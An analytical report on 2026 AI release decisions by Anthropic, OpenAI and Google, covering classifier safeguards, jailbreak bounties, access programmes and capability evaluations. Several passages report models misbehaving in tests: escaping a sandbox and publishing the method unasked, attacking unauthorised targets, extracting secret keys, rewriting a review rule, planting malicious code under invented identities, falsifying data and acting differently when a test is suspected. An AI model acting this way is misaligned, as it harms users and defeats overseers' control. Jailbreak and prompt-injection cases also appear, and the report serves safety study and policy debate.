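The classifiers also had to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, because an attacker needs answers to many. It offered rewards for finding them, and by the launch it had paid one researcher $25,000 for one, which it then fixed. Anthropic also used slower monitoring to look for abuse that the classifiers had missed. Established organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some blocks, a form of trusted access within a product otherwise open to everyone.

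ASL-3 also covered theft of the model's weights, because a thief could remove every other protection. Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise sensitive actions. It aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but did not consider itself safe from the most capable governments.

In its separate report on these safeguards, Anthropic accepts that they are weaker against an attacker who needs only a little guidance, or who takes a route to a weapon that the company has not focused on. It considers such threats less likely but is not certain of that.

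*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case of actual use from the company's September report on misuse. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The case shows that people do make such requests, but a terrorist is unlikely to need a grant application, and the user may have been a scientist with an honest purpose. Requests that the classifiers missed would be much more informative, but they are much harder to count.

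### Small groups, paper plans and a company marking its own work

Anthropic's trials had too few participants to settle a close case. The best reply is that the two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly the same ratio with different kinds of participants, and that the company also used expert questioning and automated tests. Its rule for doubtful cases also helps, since a noisy result near the limit leads to more protection, but not when chance makes a dangerous model look clearly safe.

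A more basic complaint is that the trials tested only written plans, while a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at a laboratory bench and seldom write down. Anthropic agrees that written trials are much weaker than real conditions, and says it used similar limits anyway to be cautious. That is cautious if the exercise exaggerates a model's usefulness, as it would if a lack of bench skills stops most attackers. But participants had two days and an attacker may have a year, so the exercise could also understate the model's usefulness.

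The experts Anthropic surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some thought people overrate it as a barrier. The red team also argues, in a passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials easier to get. Neither point is a substitute for laboratory experiments, and Anthropic has funded longer studies of laboratory skills.

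The cheaper alternatives to such trials are becoming less useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models now get near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. If every new model passes a test, the test cannot be used to rule out that a model is dangerous. On the virology test that Anthropic used, experts average 22.1 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored higher.

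Anthropic has continued to run trials with people. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the new model. The ratio, about 2.5, is almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, although the tasks differed and the models had improved greatly. Plans written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for plans written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. This count is more useful to a review committee than the average score, because an attacker succeeds only if a plan has no critical failures.

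Critics also object that Anthropic judges itself. Outsiders did some of the work. Deloitte marked the plans, contractors supplied participants, and outside testing partners received the full assessment, including results that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish. But Anthropic hired the markers, chose the limits and interpreted the results. Perrigo notes that no regulator checked whether the company followed its policy, and that breaking it would have had no consequences except perhaps damage to the company's reputation.

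Anthropic could also change the policy itself. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including its early-warning tests, before it reached ASL-3. By the time of Opus 4 it had published general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had a proper procedure for changes, in which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The revision of 14 May had also narrowed the security standard. According to the policy's published history, the only attackers that ASL-3 previously did not have to withstand were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded others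 as well. In February 2026 the company replaced the whole policy with a third version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Changing a security requirement eight days before a launch that depends on it looks bad even if the new wording is more realistic, because outsiders can't tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or making the launch easier. With the trials, though, Anthropic exposed itself to more criticism than its competitors did. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. The entry for each of the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, was "None".

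## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld in April 2026, released with limits in June

In April 2026, two months after adopting the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks. Nine weeks later the company released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with separate software to block its most dangerous uses.

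| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff begin using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it only to partners in Project Glasswing |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts off both models after an order from the American government |
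| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, but only some American organisations have Mythos 5 again |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases version 5.2 of both models |

### From early training to the April decision

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable in general. The company therefore ran its 24-hour check for damage to internal systems before letting staff use the model, which it had not done with any earlier model. Mythos Preview passed, and staff got the first early version on 24 February.

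The check missed a good deal, and Anthropic later admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox, a computer sealed off from other systems, and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. These were failures of the model's own behaviour, not misuse, but a criminal could have used the same skills.

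Over the next six weeks, Anthropic's researchers learned how good the model was at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had not trained it for this, and that the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working attack. Reviewers could therefore no longer assume that only skilled attackers would benefit.

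A draft announcement of the model leaked in March through an error in Anthropic's publishing system. The draft warned of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced its decision to withhold the model on 7 April. In the system card, Anthropic uses "we" throughout its account of the decision and does not name a committee or an official who made it.

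### What the tests measured

Defenders mostly need to find flaws in programs, while attackers must also write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access to it.

The clearest evidence came from tests on the Firefox web browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in version 147, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in version 148. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The company made this into a standard test, giving models five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash from the old version. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in 181 of the 250 attempts, about 72 per cent,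 and gained partial control in 29 more.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for Firefox 147 | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions | 67% | 83% |
| Taking full control of programs in about 1,000 open-source projects | None | 10 |

Anthropic ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a success would not have given an attacker control of an ordinary user's computer. Almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the tests it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

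For the open-source test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control, on ten fully patched programs. The success rate was low, but an attacker can repeat the search and needs only one success.

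Anthropic also used the model to search current software and found thousands of flaws unknown to its developers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

Professional security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws. The estimate is uncertain because the company sent the contractors the flaws it thought most severe, not a random sample.

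When Anthropic published these results, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws, so Anthropic could not safely describe most of them. For some of the unpublished reports, it released a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Readers can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had the report in April. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

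### A decision the policy did not require

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy covers catastrophic risk, which the company defines as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of cyberattacks on banks and hospitals could cost billions without meeting this definition. Anthropic assessed the model for risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research in sensitive fields, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

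Under the policy's second version, staff had to determine whether each model needed a particular AI Safety Level, as they did for Opus 4. The third version keeps capability thresholds but no longer attaches those levels to them. Instead, Anthropic must regularly publish Risk Reports covering all its models together. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain how that model changes the latest report. This requires a broader judgement than whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic acknowledges that it relies increasingly on subjective evidence, such as staff's impressions, because Mythos Preview gets top marks on many of the company's objective tests.

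Anthropic deserves credit for holding back a valuable product when its own rules would have allowed the release. But the public was relying on the judgement of the people in charge that month, since different executives could have released the model in April without breaking the policy. OpenAI's framework lists cybersecurity as a tracked category, so the same findings there would have triggered written requirements.

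The policy also gave no test for when to end the restriction. Anthropic said in April that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would try them out on a less dangerous Opus model. It did not say how well the safeguards had to work. So in June, outsiders could see that the company was satisfied but could not compare the results with a standard set in advance.

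### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

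Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After using the credits, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

The company monitored partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because defenders often need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on which partners the company chose, since a dishonest employee at one of them could have made harmful requests that were monitored but not automatically blocked.

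Value The Markets' *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) reports second-hand that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides better evidence from public records. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

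Repairs were much slower. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* reports that by June the bottleneck was checking flaws, telling developers and getting fixes installed. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. A published repair can also show attackers where to look on machines that still run the old version, so an organisation that is slow to install updates could be worse off for a while.

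### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, and Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small group of biologists a version that lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept those for cybersecurity. The company can sell one model to everybody and give different users different abilities only as long as it keeps the weights on its own servers.

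Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, like those Anthropic introduced with Opus 4. They detect requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which is the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Honest users still get a reasonable answer, and attackers get only what Opus 4.8 would already have provided, so Fable 5 adds almost no risk on the requests that the classifiers catch.

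In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5 should never help with attacks such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. It should also refuse to write exploits or break into networks, even for professional testers, because the classifiers cannot identify who has permission. Anthropic allows many lower-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but blocks a large share as a precaution. Fable 5 should help with ordinary work, such as fixing a known flaw.

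Early data suggested that Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes requests the company meant to block, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. The rate also varied widely between users. A novelist might never trigger a classifier, but a biologist would do so constantly, because Anthropic initially diverted most questions about biology and chemistry.

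Before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards. It also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak methods, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. This result outweighs the reassurance from the 1,000 hours, because a criminal group can hire experts and take its time. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch.

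To help with monitoring, the company began keeping all traffic from these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It promised to use the data only for safety and to record every time an employee looked at it.

One restriction had less to do with protecting the public. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the website DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 gave worse answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, and at first it sometimes did so without telling the user. After an angry reaction, Anthropic changed this within two days so that users could see when the weaker model was answering. A company has an obvious interest in not helping its rivals, and hiding such a limit among misuse safeguards makes the genuine safeguards harder to trust.

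### Shut down after three days

People soon claimed to have beaten the safeguards. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction as bypassed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a real jailbreak would have to get around the core safeguards and give meaningful help with an attack, and that the posts did not show one.

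In another bypass, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the American government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its powers over exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known time those powers had been used in this way. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody.

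In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The government's letter had not explained the concern in detail.

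Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report, and Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, ran them itself.

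Anthropic explained the incident in terms of what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly disguised harmful request is still likely to be caught. A bypass can therefore get a user answers to some of these probably harmless requests without giving access to the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor bypasses of this kind.

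Anthropic considered the problem minor but trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

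The dispute lasted nearly three weeks, partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can find out about it. Reviewers may raise the score but not lower it.

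The scale measures a jailbreak against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. This moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix immediately, but it would be a poor guide to whether models as a whole were becoming too dangerous, because small increases in danger add up.

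### Loosening the safeguards, June to November

Anthropic had made the first safeguards too strict so that it could release the model sooner, and it spent the following months narrowing them. It revised the biology classifier to let through many more harmless questions. Narrowing the cybersecurity safeguards was harder because the models kept improving. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the safety margin again to match the model's greater skill, but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale.

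Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The drop in blocked requests does not show that the safeguards are as strong. Suppose a classifier used to block 100 requests, 90 harmless and 10 harmful, and now blocks only 45 of them. The 55 it now allows could all be harmless, or they could include all 10 harmful ones. Outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests get through to tell which had happened.

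Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards, was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its sandbox in controlled tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). The lower escape risk matters for companies that let the model work on their own networks, but it doesn't protect against a user who means harm.

### Was the danger real?

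Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic for leaving out the comparisons readers would need to judge its claims, and for preventing independent checks by withholding the model. Others thought the company was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cybersecurity tests and that its launch had not led to a disaster.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports an outside test by the AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before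 April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate on the network could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because it had no active defenders or security software and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but that it was not known whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports Anthropic's decision, since many small organisations are poorly defended.

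The institute's first test probably understated the danger. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. According to Epoch AI, the stronger version, which Anthropic gave to partners, later completed that simulation as well, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI also says that Mythos Preview seemed similar to GPT-5.5 partly because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

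Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch, an outside group, has supplied the comparison that Khlaaf wanted for exploits, and the result favours Anthropic. If other developers follow the trend, withholding the model could help for roughly seven months.

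Her objection is much stronger for finding flaws. Recorded flaws rose sharply when companies had up to $100 million of free use to look for them, so some of the rise may be due to the free use rather than the model. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools.

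Settling the question would require testing an older model, or a team using ordinary tools, with the same budget and on the same programs. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. This would still help defenders, who have more reports than they can handle.

Khlaaf's complaint about access was only partly met. A government institute and several private testers had the model, and people will be able to use the hashes to check some of Anthropic's claims later. But Anthropic chose the testers, and independent researchers who doubted the results could not try the model themselves. Critics of GPT-2 had made the same complaint.

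### Caution and commercial interest

Anthropic also stood to gain from announcing a model that was too dangerous to sell. The announcement advertised the model's abilities and brought in some of the world's largest companies as users, which would pay high prices once their free credits ran out. The timing of the general release raised similar doubts. It came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares on the stock market, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 then because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

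If Anthropic withheld the model for publicity, it probably exaggerated the danger, but if it released Fable 5 to impress investors, the danger was probably real and the company played it down. The outside tests count against the first suspicion but leave the second open, because they concern the model's abilities and not the safeguards. The best evidence on the safeguards is mixed. The American testers praised them, according to Anthropic, but the British institute made early progress towards a universal jailbreak.

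Anthropic also lost nine weeks of general sales by withholding the model, although the loss may be smaller than it seems. In June the company was so short of computing capacity that it planned to take Fable 5 out of its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks. If it was equally short in April, it could not have served everyone anyway.

### Choosing who gets access

A company that gives a powerful tool to only some people also decides who gains an advantage. Glasswing's first partners could repair their systems before similar models reached everyone else. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security to other businesses, so they also gained experience that smaller competitors could not get. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of Fable 5's limits who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is bad for humanity overall.

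The case for starting with large technology companies is that their repairs protect other people. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, anyone who installs the update benefits, including a school with no connection to Anthropic. Large companies also have staff who can check thousands of reports, and each additional partner is another place from which access could leak. This reasoning clearly supports choosing Apple and the Linux Foundation, but JPMorganChase is harder to justify because repairs to much of a bank's own software protect only that bank and its customers.

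The first group included no power, water or health care organisations, though attacks on them could do the most direct harm. They waited eight weeks, until the expansion of 2 June. Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries, and it published no selection criteria, so organisations it left out could not easily tell why. Nationality then became a criterion too. Under the June order, everyone lost access to Mythos 5, including foreign partners, but some American organisations regained it first. Attackers ignore this distinction, and much of the open-source software that American companies use has maintainers abroad.

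Anthropic has since moved from choosing partners to taking applications. When it released Mythos 5, it promised a more systematic way to get access, but Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic introduced the new system on 6 October, when it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. By November, it was inviting organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

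An application process is fairer than an invitation because small security firms can at least apply. But Anthropic still judges the applications, including those from companies that compete with its partners or with Anthropic itself. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. The Microsoft-led DNA team had already let IBBIS decide who could read its sensitive data. Doing the same for Mythos would be harder, because an outside body would be deciding who could buy one of Anthropic's most valuable products.

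## Three release decisions in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

By September 2026 OpenAI and Google also had models with strong cybersecurity skills, and within four weeks they made three different decisions about releasing them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but reserved some of its abilities for vetted users. OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon and at first gave it only to organisations that defend computer systems.

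| Model and date | Decision | Main ground | First users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Public release, with advanced cybersecurity work kept for vetted users | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Cancellation | The model's own conduct | No customers |
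| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Staged release | A head start for defenders | Vetted organisations in Google's Fairwind Program |

### The delay before GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security test. Fortune (2026) reports that the break-in involved Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, but not Astra itself. OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its systems better and expanded its monitoring.

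OpenAI soon had a second reason for delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced in early August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and told the White House that it would delay the release. Anthropic had applied a similar rule for doubtful cases to Claude Opus 4, but the consequences were heavier for OpenAI because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

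OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's internal safeguards. Staff encrypted the saved copies of the model and limited access to them. A monitoring system checked every task in which an Astra model used tools, and alerted people who could stop the task. New versions had to pass tests of their conduct before any employees could use them, and at first only a restricted group could. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, and some small experimental runs for longer.

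Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to treat either message with some care. The planned release date had been unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how many weeks OpenAI's caution delayed the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release, uses "we" throughout and does not name the people who made the decision.

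### What the Critical rating rests on

A model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (specially protected) critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model writes exploits for known flaws, and Astra scored 100 per cent. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text. It also found and exploited two flaws that were new to OpenAI, which is reporting them to the software's maintainers.

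Specialists then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it chained exploits to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. Anthropic had left the sandbox out of its Firefox test of Mythos Preview, so Astra's browser attack was harder in that respect. But it was a single demonstration, whereas Anthropic reported a success rate over 250 attempts.

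One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so the rating depends partly on a judgement that the skill would carry over to other systems. Erring on the side of caution is reasonable here, as it was for Anthropic with Opus 4, because unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones.

### The safeguards that OpenAI held sufficient

OpenAI planned for two routes to severe harm. One was misuse, in which a malicious user could get Astra to attack a hardened system. The other was that the model could attack such a system without anybody asking.

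OpenAI relied on three defences against malicious users: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and slower checks that look for abuse afterwards. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, so about a fifth as many got through with Astra. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote the fixed set of prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that the score reflects only familiar attacks.

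An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the system card's jailbreak tests exclude the classifiers, which would block some of the answers. Each attempt also gives the monitoring another chance to flag the account. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests and set its monitoring to use more context, which makes it harder to split an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

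Criminals can misuse an agent that someone else is using. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an honest user's agent reads and follows them. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks. It estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed against Astra 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

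OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to the public product to guard against unauthorised acts by the model itself. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and stop a task that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the model continues, while a task running through a developer's own software simply stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

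At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access next to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, a form of trusted access for defensive work. The V8 results come from the model with Daybreak Blue access, so they show what vetted users, not the public, could do with it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that even the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations.

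On this basis, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase from its framework. *Path to Astra* does not quantify that phrase, so readers can see that Astra refused more than its predecessor but not how much it needed to refuse to meet the standard.

### How Astra behaved in tests

The system card gives much more detail about the second route. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where a model might get round a restriction, mostly with the production safeguards switched off. The first five rows of the table give the share of runs in which the model misbehaved.

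| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or bypassed an action that a safety check had just refused | 5% | None |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | None |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | None |
| Caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
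| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The third test imitates the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a set of hacking puzzles and put a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in more than half the runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so they could not have been part of the training.

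For the last row, OpenAI took past coding tasks from its own employees and had each model redo the final step with simulated tools. A serious flag meant conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user had asked why some notifications arrived twice, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, Astra rewrote a rule that allowed only reviewed code to go live. Such conduct was rare, at 0.063 per cent of tasks, but a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work may not resemble its customers'.

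Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a fully simulated environment, on difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra sometimes tried to slip malicious code into unrelated open-source software, and invented identities to win the trust of the software's developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Careful instructions could therefore prevent most of this behaviour, but many users will not think to forbid attacks on unrelated software.

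Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. Yet Apollo did not consider low rates of misconduct substantial evidence either way, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did so in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

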